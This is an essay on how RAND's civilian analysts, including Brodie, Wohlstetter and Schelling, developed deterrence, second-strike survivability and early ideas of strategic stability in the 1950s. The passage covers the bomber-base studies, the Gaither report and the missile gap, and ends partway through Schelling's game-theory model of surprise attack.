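# Civilian strategists at RAND and the invention of nuclear arms control

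## What RAND was and why the Air Force paid civilians to study nuclear war

The RAND Corporation is a non-profit research organisation in Santa Monica, California. It began in 1946 as Project RAND, a contract under which the US Army Air Forces, soon to become the Air Force, paid civilians to study air warfare. In the 1950s and 1960s, some of its analysts worked with colleagues at American universities to develop much of the theory that the United States came to use in managing its nuclear weapons. Schutte's biography of the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall, *Casting Net Assessment* (2015), describes them as a community of civilian defence strategists trying to work out how the atomic age had changed war. They helped form the idea of arms control, meaning cooperation between adversaries to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, whether or not they reduce their weapons.

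RAND's civilian strategists helped invent arms control while working for the Air Force, a service built around bombers, even though restraint was not part of their original assignment. How that happened bears on the current question of whether the companies that build the most advanced AI could shape the rules for military AI from the inside.

### How the project began

By late 1944 the generals could see that the scientists who had given them radar would soon return to their universities. On 7 November General H. H. Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, sent the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán a memorandum on postwar research, asking how the service might keep the scientists' help. RAND traced its origin to that memorandum in an address to Air Force advisers around early 1955. The idea of Project RAND came out of talks in the Pentagon in late 1945, and the Douglas Aircraft Company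 took on the work.

RAND's civilians had a wide brief from the start, and their first assignment was to study whether a satellite was feasible. Major General Curtis LeMay wanted the study within three weeks, knowing that the Navy, a rival service, had hired two contractors to report on the same subject. RAND's report came in two days before the Navy's, according to Bruno Augenstein, a RAND veteran who wrote an essay for the project's fiftieth-anniversary volume in 1996. The report ran to more than 200 pages, according to RAND's *Our History*, and Sputnik proved it right more than a decade later.

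Douglas sold aircraft to the Air Force, so it could hardly give disinterested advice on which aircraft to buy, and a council of aircraft executives governed the project. Smith (1967), in *The future of the not-for-profit corporations*, gave the fear of such conflicts as one reason government agencies turned to bodies like RAND after the war. The agencies also lacked staff for the work, and civil service rules made it hard to hire any. In its address to the advisers, RAND gave a blander reason for leaving Douglas, that the group had outgrown the arrangement. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the new corporation to 14 May 1948. The Ford Foundation lent it $1 million without interest and guaranteed a bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*. In November the Air Force contract moved from Douglas to RAND.

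### Money, questions and secrets

The contract's 1946 statement of work, which came out of LeMay's office, asked RAND to recommend "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities" for air warfare. RAND told the advisers that the key word was "preferred", and that both parties understood it as an economist would, to mean the way of doing a job that has the lowest cost or achieves the most for a fixed budget. That definition doesn't cover whether the job is worth doing. But the Air Force regulation that governed the project called for independent analysis of alternative strategies, which gave analysts some grounds for raising that question.

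At first, nearly all of RAND's money came from the Air Force. RAND also worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons, and paid for a little research of its own, largely out of its earnings on government contracts. Frank Stanton, a broadcasting executive who chaired RAND's board in the 1960s, recalled in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006) that RAND was then ceasing to be wholly supported by the Air Force. He wanted at least half of its income to come from non-military projects.

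The 1996 volume lists among RAND's founding principles that it should decide, as far as possible, what it studied, and a committee of its own managers kept the programme under review. In practice, RAND and the Air Force seldom differed much over what to study. When the agencies of the Air Staff, the service's headquarters, drew up a list of long-range problems in about 1954, RAND found that it was already studying most of them or had scheduled them. RAND took this as a sign of good understanding, though a sceptic could as easily conclude that its analysts had learnt to be curious about whatever their sponsor cared about.

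RAND had almost no competence in logistics and recommended that another organisation study it, but the Air Force also pressed RAND to take on this subject until it agreed. On Soviet politics and economics, by contrast, the RAND specialist Jonathan Pollack writes in the 1996 volume that the sponsor gave no significant guidance.

No university could match RAND's access to secrets. The Air Force opened its operations, technology, intelligence and plans to RAND, and analysts travelled constantly to headquarters, commands and contractors. In another part of the interview at Columbia University Libraries, Stanton remembered very senior officers and RAND's trustees sitting in on the same briefings. Secrecy also applied inside RAND's building, where an electronic lock separated the physicists from everybody else, according to a note in *The Science of Strategy*, a chapter on RAND's theories of deterrence.

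RAND reported its results first to the Air Force. It considered personal contact with the officers concerned the quickest and most effective channel, followed by briefings, formal recommendations to the Air Staff and classified reports. The Air Force also encouraged RAND to publish its unclassified work, and by the mid-1950s sixteen books had appeared, mostly on political science, economics and mathematics. An analyst could therefore build a public reputation while arguing from secret material in private. But the Air Staff could still delay the release of results, as it did in the late 1950s with a RAND study of how a limited nuclear war might arise in Iran. Conventional thinking at the time dealt only with all-out intercontinental war. Jack Ellis, who worked on the study, recounts this in the 1996 volume.

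### The bomb and the purpose of armed forces

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the first atomic bomb fell on Japan. Within days he had set aside his work on sea power. *The Absolute Weapon*, which he edited and partly wrote, appeared in 1946. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013) reprints the passages that made the book famous.

Brodie observed that ordinary bombs could already destroy a city. The new weapon packed the violence of a long war into a few days. Many intelligent people concluded that armies and navies had become pointless, because whoever struck first would win before the victim could mobilise. Brodie thought they had forgotten retaliation. If the victim can still hit back, the attacker gains little by destroying the other side's cities some hours or days before losing its own, and no victory is worth losing them. Retaliation does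 not have to be certain to deter an attack, because the attacker only has to believe there is a good chance of it. Having more bombs does not help much either, because the side with more would still suffer incalculable destruction.

Brodie concluded from this that the first step in American security was to guarantee the means of retaliating in kind after an attack. More broadly, he wrote that the chief purpose of the military establishment had until then been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

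This is called deterrence, which means keeping an opponent from attacking by the prospect of losses greater than any gain. It differs from disarmament, which treats reducing or abolishing weapons as a goal in itself. Under Brodie's approach, a country keeps its forces to prevent war without having to use them.

The argument that the bomb restrains aggression assumes that the victim can be counted on to retaliate, but bombers parked on a known airfield may not survive a surprise attack. Most later nuclear strategy deals with this problem. Strategists came to distinguish between a first strike, which is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, and a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with great damage after absorbing such an attack. Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces rather than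 its cities. It may be more humane, but weapons that can hit bombers on the ground are also the weapons a country would want for a first strike.

### What the bombers were for

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the Air Force's nuclear bombers and later its land-based long-range missiles, planned to win a nuclear war. Its plan called for opening attacks on 70 target areas over about thirty days under TROJAN, the war plan in force when the *Harmon Report* (1949) officially appraised what atomic bombing would do to the Soviet Union. By 1954, SAC planned to leave the Soviet Union in ruins within two hours, according to *A Smoking Radiating Ruin at the End of Two Hours* (Moore 1954), a top-secret memorandum by a Navy captain about a briefing SAC gave to officers of all the services at its Omaha headquarters.

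A 1956 SAC target study listed more than 1,200 cities from East Germany to China and marked 179 aiming points in Moscow, according to the National Security Archive. Early in the war, SAC would have attacked Soviet air power with bombs of 1.7 to 9 megatons (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT), exploded at ground level. Some of the air force targets were command centres inside Moscow and Leningrad, so for people living there, counterforce strikes (attacks on military forces) would have differed little from the bombing of cities.

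According to Carl Builder, another RAND analyst writing in the 1996 volume, Air Force planners in the early 1950s made these plans assuming they would somehow get enough warning to launch their bombers before the Soviet ones took off, which amounted to a first strike. If they did get that warning, it hardly mattered whether the bases could survive an attack. RAND's studies of bomber bases challenged that assumption.

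In January 1954 the Eisenhower administration put this force at the centre of its foreign policy. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles (1954), defended the change largely as a way to save money. Security at home and abroad was costing more than $50 billion a year, and the budget deficit for 1954 was expected to be $11 billion. If the United States planned to meet every attack where it came, it would have to prepare for war in the Arctic and in the tropics, with old weapons and with new. Dulles compared the new policy to the way householders lock their doors but rely on a system that punishes burglars instead of posting an armed guard in every home. The United States would "depend primarily upon a great capacity to retaliate, instantly", by means and at places of its own choosing. The policy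 became known as massive retaliation, after Dulles's phrase "massive retaliatory power".

A threat to destroy Soviet cities was believable as a response to an attack on American cities, but much less so as a response to the seizure of some territory in Asia, especially once Soviet bombers could reach the United States. A Soviet leader who doubted the threat might make one small gain after another, and if he was wrong to doubt it, he would turn a minor crisis into a nuclear war. Critics at the time emphasized this danger of escalation, according to the commentary in a textbook reprint of Dulles's speech. Dulles was soon explaining the policy to the press and to Congress. He told reporters, in remarks that appear in TIME's *STRATEGY*, that the speech had not promised instant retaliation and that the essential thing was to have the capacity. His explanation made the policy less alarming but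 also made the threat vaguer.

In its address to the Air Force advisers about a year after Dulles's speech, RAND warned that the Soviet Union might use the threat of all-out war as cover for gains in "limited or peripheral actions". The speaker thought it was reasonably clear what the Air Force should do in a full-scale war, but less obvious how it could be of use in a limited war, one in which both sides hold back on aims, weapons, targets or territory. RAND was only beginning to study that question.

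### The analysts and their methods

The early staff brought technique to RAND, but few of them knew much about strategy. James Digby, who worked there for 40 years, recalls in the 1996 volume that one colleague had the library order the works of Sun Tzu and another organised games of Kriegspiel, the blind chess of the old German General Staff.

RAND's main technique was systems analysis, which compares whole ways of doing a military job by their cost and effect against an enemy who adapts. For example, an analyst would compare two bomber forces, including their tankers, bases and crews, rather than just the speed and range of two bombers, and ask which force would destroy more targets for the same money once Soviet defences had adjusted to it. Nobody is expert in all of that, so RAND used mixed teams. For a study of air defence that began in 1949, Ed Barlow, a radar designer, drew a flow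 chart and assigned a specialist to each box, from the Soviet threat to fighter design. The team then worked through the consequences under a range of assumptions. The results of such analysis can be no better than the numbers that go in. *The Science of Strategy* cites a severe critic, the political scientist Philip Green, who held that some of RAND's best-known "calculations" about nuclear war were merely values that the analyst had assigned.

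RAND's other speciality was game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. It appealed to people thinking about two nuclear powers, each trying to guess what the other would do.

Brodie left Yale for the RAND staff and wrote *Strategy in the Missile Age* there. Albert Wohlstetter, a staff member trained in mathematical logic, led the bomber base studies. Herman Kahn, a staff physicist, studied civil defence and wrote *On Thermonuclear War*, which Green was criticizing. William Kaufmann, a political scientist, joined the staff from Princeton and became the chief advocate of counterforce. Fred Iklé, a sociologist on the staff, studied the danger of accidental war. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist from Harvard, was a consultant before he joined the staff. Thomas Schelling remained a university economist but spent long stretches at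 RAND as a consultant, and he did more than anyone to turn game theory into a theory of deterrence.

How much these analysts influenced the Air Force is disputed. By 1961 LeMay, whose office had written RAND's terms of reference, was Air Force chief of staff and, according to *The Science of Strategy*, furious at what he saw as RAND's treason against the service that had nurtured it. His anger suggests that RAND was not simply telling the Air Force what it wanted to hear. But that same year Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, brought several RAND analysts into the Pentagon, and their influence may have come more from his patronage than from their arguments. Builder recalls that RAND's managers grew nervous when a study threatened to challenge a client.

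The question about each episode is whether the analysts changed what the military did or supplied reasons for what it already wanted. RAND claims that its theories of deterrence "helped forestall the use of nuclear weapons", but nobody can know whether a nuclear war would have happened without them. The analysts' influence on bases, orders and treaties is easier to check. The best evidence comes from cases in which the Air Force or the government had one plan, the analysts argued for another, and the outcome matched the analysts' advice, provided that budgets, new technology or a president's own wishes do not explain that outcome just as well.

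## The bomber base studies and the second-strike force, 1951 to 1959

In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND how SAC should base its bombers overseas. That May Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, offered the question to Albert Wohlstetter, who was new to defence work after several years at a company that made prefabricated houses. According to Zarate and Sokolski (2009), whose *Nuclear Heuristics* is a sympathetic edition of papers by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, he at first took it for a routine logistics problem and accepted it only after thinking it over for a weekend. A lot of money was at stake, since Congress had appropriated $3.5 billion for fiscal 1952 alone to build bases at home and abroad under SAC's existing plan.

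Wohlstetter worked with the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz. They ended up arguing against SAC's plan, so their study is a fair first test of whether RAND's analysts could change what the Air Force did.

### Four ways to base a bomber

The team's final report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954; RAND R-266), started from the force the Air Force had planned for 1956. This consisted mainly of about 1,600 B-47 jet bombers and RB-47s, the reconnaissance version. A B-47 could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Strategic Air Command would also have about 300 of the older and larger B-36s, a first wing of B-52s and some 720 tanker aircraft.

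In peacetime most of these aircraft would sit on 30 bases in the United States, 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from their targets in the Soviet industrial heartland. When war began, nearly all the medium bombers would move to about 70 bases overseas. They would fight from roughly half of these and use the rest as stopping places.

The team judged bases by four distances: to the targets, to the best points of entry through Soviet defences, to the source of supplies, and to the airfields from which the Soviet Union could attack. A base close to its targets is also close to the enemy's bombers, so no site could do well on all four. They compared four systems:

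- advanced bases, from which bombers would fight close to the Soviet Union;
- intermediate bases, also overseas but farther back;
- American bases with refuelling in the air;
- American bases with refuelling on the ground, at overseas airfields where the bombers would stop briefly.

The team accepted SAC's mission and looked for the cheapest way to carry it out. They compared options by the cost of destroying a given set of Soviet targets, which in most of the calculations was 80 per cent of an industrial target list.

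Tankers could extend a B-47's range to any distance, but this was very expensive because each extra stretch required more of them. A force able to strike at 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one operating at the bomber's unrefuelled 1,750. At 4,200 miles it cost five times as much, and at 5,200 ten times. Refuelling on the ground was far cheaper. A refuelling base added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s based in the United States, while operating the wing from a full base overseas added more than 50 per cent to its peacetime cost.

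The team's estimates of what Soviet atomic bombs could do to parked aircraft ruled out the advanced bases, though they might still have looked attractive on cost and range alone. Even in the United States, a single mass raid that used 120 bombs against SAC could destroy or badly damage 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if their bases had no adequate warning. With warning, the loss fell below 20 per cent because crews could fly the aircraft away. But many of the American bases were too near the edge of the planned radar network to get that warning.

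Overseas bases would have hardly any warning. Five-sixths of the planned bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where aircraft could approach low or a submarine could launch a missile. A few bombs would be enough to destroy most of the bombers that had survived the attack on the United States.

Wohlstetter's team then looked for ways to protect the overseas bases and found that the Soviet Union could easily counter each one. It could build more bombs to match any additional bases. Spreading aircraft within a base helped against medium-sized bombs but not large ones. Moving back to intermediate bases reduced the number of raids the enemy could mount, but one atomic raid was enough, and the move added the costs of longer flights. Intermediate bases did worst in the final comparison.

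Ground refuelling avoided the problem by basing the bombers elsewhere. A B-47 would stay only two or three hours at an airfield near Soviet territory. SAC would have many more of these airfields than its traffic required, would use them irregularly, and could put out dummy bombers and fly feints. An attack would probably hit only fuel tanks and an empty runway. With airfields all around the Soviet Union, bombers could also enter from the south under cover of darkness, and Soviet fighters would have to spread out.

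Without counting any Soviet attack on the bases, the team estimated that a campaign with air refuelling would cost 3.2 times as much as the same campaign with ground refuelling. This understated the cost of air refuelling, because it left out the bombers that SAC would probably lose through repeated refuelling in flight. When the team included a Soviet attack with 30 bombs of 100 kilotons each, a force on advanced bases cost more than the ground-refuelled force based in the United States but less than the air-refuelled one. With 120 bombs, it cost as much as the air-refuelled force, while the cost of ground refuelling barely changed. Nobody in Washington knew how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956, so it would have been worth paying more for a system that worked about as well against 120 bombs as against 30, but ground refuelling also cost less than the alternatives.

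But the yardstick soon became outdated, because it assumed a campaign in which the same bombers flew repeated missions. By 1958 Wohlstetter himself thought American hydrogen bombs had made such a campaign unnecessary and Soviet ones had made it unworkable.

### How the Air Force came to agree

The team finished a shorter staff report in March 1953, more than a year before R-266 came out. According to Zarate and Sokolski, many people in the Defense Department, the Air Force and SAC resisted its conclusions, some by reflex, and Wohlstetter and his colleagues spent several months briefing them. The study also had support from General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, who had asked RAND in 1952 to speed it up, according to the project history in RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956).

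An Air Staff committee completed its own analysis of the study on 1 September 1953. RAND later listed this analysis among several studies that found a feasible attack on SAC would be devastating. Zarate and Sokolski write that by the end of 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion and begun planning to move SAC's principal bases to the United States.

It is harder to say how much of this was RAND's doing. R-266 calls SAC's overseas plan the "formerly programmed" system, and Zarate and Sokolski take the phrase as evidence of RAND's success, because the Air Force had changed its plan before the report was published. But Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the change to the growing Soviet nuclear stockpile. They also stressed how much of their preferred system already existed. The heavy bombers were to stage through overseas bases much as they recommended, and the programme's overseas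 sites covered most of the regions they wanted.

Greater aircraft range does not explain why SAC brought its bombers home. As Wohlstetter pointed out in 1958, the B-47 had roughly the same radius as its predecessors, the B-29 and B-50, and the early B-52 had roughly that of the B-36. The growth of the Soviet stockpile is a better explanation, because it would have made the overseas bases look worse every year whether or not RAND had studied them. RAND probably hastened a change that Soviet bombs were already forcing, and steered SAC toward a cheaper arrangement than an all-tanker force.

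The Air Force also altered the advice. R-266 proposed that bombers land overseas both on the way to their targets and on the way back. SAC came to use the bases mainly for refuelling after a strike, and by 1958 Wohlstetter called missions that needed a landing before the target "doubtful". Later in the decade, under a scheme called Reflex Action, SAC kept some bombers on alert at overseas bases, exposing them to the kind of attack that R-266 had described.

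RAND's base study contributed a comparison of whole basing systems that combined the costs of range, supply and Soviet attack in a single total. But the Air Force had posed the question, and its Air Defense Command reported on the defence of the United States against air attack in February 1953, a month before RAND's staff report. A board of three senior generals had called for a bomber force on constant alert as early as 1945. RAND is therefore half right about the base study when it claims, in a history of its air base research up to 2020, to have led its sponsors "at critical junctures", identifying threats and solutions well before others acknowledged them.

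According to the same history, R-266 did not explicitly discuss what vulnerable bombers meant for deterrence. The long-range missile then prompted that discussion.

### From striking power to striking back

Evacuation had been the best protection for bombers in the United States, and it depended on hours of warning. In early 1954, before R-266 came out, Wohlstetter and Hoffman calculated in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) what would happen once the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles. Improved radar might give two and a half to three minutes' notice, which "would barely permit even prayer". A salvo of about 150 missiles could destroy more than 80 per cent of SAC's bombers, with at least 95 per cent confidence.

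Their answer was to exploit the missile's poor aim. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the missiles will fall. If C is the CEP and R is the distance at which the explosion destroys the target, the chance that one missile succeeds is:

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

Early missiles might have a CEP (C) of three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet. A half-megaton warhead would destroy an unprotected bomber up to 17,400 feet away, so this lethal radius (R) nearly equals C, and the missile has about a one in two chance of destroying the bomber. An underground shelter able to withstand 55 pounds per square inch of blast pressure cuts R to 3,600 feet and the chance to about 3 per cent. A stronger shelter, vulnerable only if it lay within the crater or its lip, would cut R to 600 feet and the chance to less than 0.1 per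 cent, though nobody yet knew whether engineers could build one. Because the chance depends on the square of the ratio of R to C, hardening improves the force's survival much faster than adding bombers or bases does.

Wohlstetter and Hoffman put the cost of the lesser shelter at about $567,000. They also argued that if a strategic force was unprotected and could not survive an attack, its owner could rely on it only by striking first. Because the other side would know this, both sides would become "trigger happy".

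RAND's 1956 report R-290, on the American ability to strike back, built on this work. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and Rowen asked how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack designed by a sensible enemy. They used what RAND described as reasonable-to-low estimates of Soviet strength and mostly optimistic ones of American readiness. They still found that a well-planned attack could prevent the United States from mounting a retaliatory strike of any size.

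The bomber bases were few and poorly protected, so a raid small enough to escape detection could still be lethal. The radar net had large gaps, especially to the south, and crews took too long to respond even with warning. Bombers that escaped would have had few prepared airfields to go to, and a second raid could have caught them there.

Official war games had missed much of this because their designers usually fixed the amount of warning in advance. The simulated Soviet bombers flew into the defences they were meant to test, whereas a real attacker would have flown around or under them.

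RAND recommended about fifty measures, including extending radar cover southward, speeding up the decision to evacuate, preparing alternative airfields, improving communications, and sheltering aircraft and key crews against missiles. The measures depended on one another, since a faster alert is of little use to a base that gets no warning. The whole programme would cost about 5 per cent of what the government planned to spend on SAC and its defence, and less than $60 million had to be committed at once.

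R-290 took no position on how many bombers SAC should have. RAND insisted only that the 5 per cent was vital at every size of force it had studied. This was tactful, since the Air Force could accept all of R-290 and still ask for more B-52s. But the report's reasoning was also an argument against a race in numbers. RAND called matching the Russians plane for plane "irrelevant to the problem of deterrence", and named the ability to protect one's own force as the main element of "stability".

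According to Zarate and Sokolski, many of the fifty measures became practice, though some took years. One of them was the fail-safe procedure, under which bombers turn back unless they receive an order to go on. By 1960 SAC kept about a third of its bombers on ground alert, ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Missiles moved into underground silos. Engineers had assumed that no structure could resist more than 30 or 40 pounds per square inch, until Paul Weidlinger, working with Wohlstetter's team, designed a silo that could take 200. Concern at RAND about SAC's fragile telephone lines led the RAND engineer Paul Baran to develop packet switching, which the internet now uses.

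SAC did not build the bomber shelters. It preferred to get its aircraft into the air, although RAND had warned that this relied on unrealistic estimates of how much warning a missile attack would give and how many bombers could take off in time.

### The six hurdles

R-290 was secret. The public version of its argument was *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), which RAND issued in November 1958 and *Foreign Affairs* printed in shortened form the following January. Wohlstetter disputed the belief that, since both sides had hydrogen bombs, neither could attack and deterrence was therefore automatic. He found this belief nearly everywhere, from Winston Churchill to the leaders of both American parties.

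He took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with missiles to carry them, and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, an attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was counting bombs before the attack, when only those that arrived afterwards would matter. Even in very strong shelters at ten separate places, the chance of a single one of those bombers surviving was on the order of one in a million. A force that is to strike back has to clear six hurdles:

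1. It must run steadily in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms that lead to war.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. It must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. It must destroy its targets in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

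No weapon did well at all six. The Navy's planned Polaris submarines were hard to find and so would survive, but orders might not reach them. Their small missiles also had little room for decoys against Soviet defences and lacked the power or accuracy to destroy sheltered targets.

A calculation with invented figures shows why survival mattered so much to Wohlstetter. Suppose a force gets over the peacetime hurdle, and each of its bombers then has a 0.2 chance of surviving the attack, 0.9 of receiving the order, 0.9 of arriving, 0.6 of penetrating the defences and 0.8 of destroying its target. The table shows the average number of bombers left after each hurdle for three forces.

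| | 100 bombers, survival 0.2 | 200 bombers, survival 0.2 | 100 bombers, survival 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive the attack | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Receive the order | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Arrive | 16.2 | 32.4 | 48.6 |
| Penetrate defences | 9.7 | 19.4 | 29.2 |
| Destroy the target | about 8 | about 16 | about 23 |

Doubling the force doubles the number of targets destroyed, at roughly double the cost. Tripling the bombers' chance of survival triples the number, and R-290 had estimated that protection would cost about a twentieth of the budget. Improving the odds at a hurdle that most bombers already clear achieves little. Even if every surviving bomber received its order, the first force would still destroy fewer than nine targets.

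The sum is too simple because the hurdles affect each other. A larger wave of bombers can swamp the defences, so doubling the force might do better than the table shows. But if the extra bombers share the old bases, each enemy bomb destroys more aircraft, and the chance of survival falls.

Wohlstetter also compared each side's costs. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while an enemy missile able to destroy it on the ground might cost $16 million. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker still had a cost advantage of about ten to one. A defender that simply bought more unprotected bombers would therefore lose the race.

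Wohlstetter's advice on missiles in Europe had less effect. After Sputnik, the United States had offered its allies Thor and Jupiter missiles, which took time to fuel and had to be based within range of a huge Soviet force. Wohlstetter doubted that they would survive to retaliate. But they could do real damage if fired first, so Soviet planners might reasonably take them for first-strike weapons. The United States still deployed them in Britain, Italy and Turkey, largely to reassure its allies.

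### Objections from an airman and a physicist

Some officers thought Wohlstetter had dismissed the overseas bases entirely. Major General Dale Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa, granted in *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 1959) that Soviet missiles could quickly destroy such bases. But the Soviets would have to destroy them before attacking the United States, and Smith thought this put them in a dilemma. If they struck the bases first, the United States would have warning. If they timed all their missiles to land together, radar would detect those bound for the United States while those aimed at Okinawa were still on their launchers, where the missiles on Okinawa could hit them.

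Wohlstetter (1960), in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, answered with a timetable. A missile fired on a flat path from Vladivostok would need about 24 minutes to reach the San Francisco area, and a radar in Alaska might detect it after 11. The missile meant for Okinawa would leave three minutes after that detection. In those three minutes the Americans would have to recognise the raid, decide on war, send the order, prepare a missile and land it on Vladivostok, but the missile's flight alone would take longer than three minutes.

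Wohlstetter agreed with Smith on more than the quarrel suggested. He thought overseas bases were indispensable, especially in a limited war. He also rejected "minimum deterrence", the view that a small protected force was enough and that preparing to limit the damage of a war would only provoke one. He argued that deterrence might fail, and that civil and air defences could then save tens of millions of lives. These views, and his later support for missile defence, make it hard to see him as an early advocate of small arsenals.

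P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate who had worked on military operations in the Second World War, questioned the whole enterprise. In a 1956 book he had argued that if strategic air power had abolished global war, as most people believed, the urgent problem was how little effort the West needed to keep it abolished. Wohlstetter replied that Blackett had relied on public information and so had missed a secret: hydrogen bombs could be made small enough for an intercontinental missile. Blackett had thought this unlikely, and the mistake invalidated his calculations about missile attacks on bomber bases.

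The reply was fair but incomplete, because secrecy also protected Wohlstetter from scrutiny. He gave no missile numbers or accuracies for his one-in-a-million estimate, and even if he had, an outsider could not have checked them against the classified figures.

Blackett later objected, in a 1962 passage that Zarate and Sokolski quote, that Wohlstetter had never imagined himself as a Soviet leader having to order the attack that Wohlstetter thought might be sane. Wohlstetter had already argued that deterrence was a matter of comparative risks, and that a government facing disaster might see a surprise attack as the smaller risk. A Soviet leader might be losing a war on his borders, facing revolt in Eastern Europe, or expecting an American strike. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered.

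Wohlstetter's favourite precedent was Japan in 1941, which he knew from Roberta Wohlstetter's research on Pearl Harbor. The chief of the Japanese naval staff had compared the attack to a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise waste away. In R-290, RAND had been careful to add that a Soviet attack was not imminent.

Pearl Harbor shows that governments take desperate gambles and that their victims fail to see them coming, but it is a weaker guide to whether they would gamble against hydrogen bombs. Japan did not expect to lose its cities within a day if a few American ships escaped. A Soviet planner would have had to trust that the first attempt, with weapons nobody had ever used in war, would catch almost every bomber on dozens of bases. The calculations about blast and radar were sound enough to show that such an attack could succeed on paper, but Blackett and Wohlstetter could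 only guess how a frightened government would weigh that chance.

### The Gaither report and the missile gap

RAND's warning also reached the White House through the Gaither report in November 1957, a month after Sputnik. President Eisenhower had asked a panel of outside experts to study civil defence, and they widened the study to all of nuclear strategy. The report took its popular name from the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer who had helped turn Project RAND into a corporation and chaired its board.

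The Gaither report warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might leave SAC almost completely vulnerable. Much as R-290 had, it called for quicker reactions, dispersed bases and shelters for bombers. But it also called for several times as many missiles as the government had planned, and for fallout shelters for the population at about $25 billion. Its proposals would cost roughly $44 billion over five years, when the whole defence budget was about $40 billion a year. The report's diagnosis was close to RAND's, but its programme cost far more, and a good part of the money would have gone to the larger forces that RAND had said would not solve the problem by themselves. Eisenhower refused most of it, though he approved some steps to speed up SAC's response.

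The report was secret, but newspapers soon had the gist of it. It fed the belief in a "missile gap", a dangerous Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, as did intelligence forecasts that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. That August the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which put the United States ahead.

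Wohlstetter's central argument did not depend on a Soviet lead. Bombers caught on the ground are useless whether the enemy has more bombers or fewer, and he repeatedly said that counting weapons on each side missed the point. His sense of urgency depended more on expected Soviet strength. In 1954 he and Hoffman treated 150 Soviet missiles by about 1960 as a modest assumption, and in 1958 he warned that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments of the coming decade.

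RAND had tried to be cautious by assuming less than the intelligence estimates allowed, and had even remarked that such estimates tended to run low. But the estimates were several times too high, and RAND's discount was not enough to correct them. Still, bases and silos took years to build, and planners in 1956 could not wait for photographs that arrived in 1960.

The photographs also showed that the Soviet force was the exposed one. The few Soviet missiles stood on open pads and needed hours of preparation before launch, while SAC had hundreds of bombers on alert. By Wohlstetter's own reasoning, Soviet leaders had more cause than American leaders to fear a surprise attack in 1961.

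## Schelling's model of surprise attack and the idea of stability, 1958

Wohlstetter had asked whether a calculating enemy could destroy SAC in one blow. In early 1958 Thomas Schelling took up a different danger, that two governments that both want peace might still go to war because each suspects the other is about to attack. He was then in London on sabbatical from Yale, after a summer at RAND.

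Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, tried to model that suspicion mathematically. RAND issued the paper in a series for work that people usually did in their own time, whereas the bomber base study had answered a question from the Air Staff. Wilson (2019) drew on conversations with Schelling for *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history of the paper, but could not establish why Schelling chose the subject. Schelling said only that it had "seemed a problem to understand". Strategists came to credit the paper with the idea of strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis or after a false alarm.

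### The burglar and the first game

The version of the paper in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) opens with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, the man may think that the burglar thinks so, and each then has a reason to fire in self-defence. A temptation to shoot first that is too weak to matter by itself might grow as each man allows for the other's fear. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to people who reasoned correctly, or only to people who panicked.

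He first thought of writing the fear as a chain of probabilities: the chance P₁ that the other man really wants to shoot, the chance P₂ that he thinks I want to, the chance P₃ that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. The overall chance that he shoots would be

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

But each number in the chain was a separate guess. The third could not be derived from the first two, so the formula could not show fear growing.

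Schelling then modeled the problem as a game between two countries. Peace is worth 1 to each of them. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Both would therefore choose peace if they could count on it. But each has a known probability, P, of attacking against its better judgement, through madness or by mistake.

Suppose that h is 0.5 and P is 0.2 for both. A country that attacks gains 0.5 if the other holds back, which happens eight times in ten, so attacking is worth 0.4. Holding back is worth 0.64, even after the country allows for its own chance of a slip. Both hold back. If P is 0.8 for both, attacking is worth 0.1 and holding back only 0.04, so both attack. In general, the two countries hold back as long as each one's P meets the condition

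P < 1 − h

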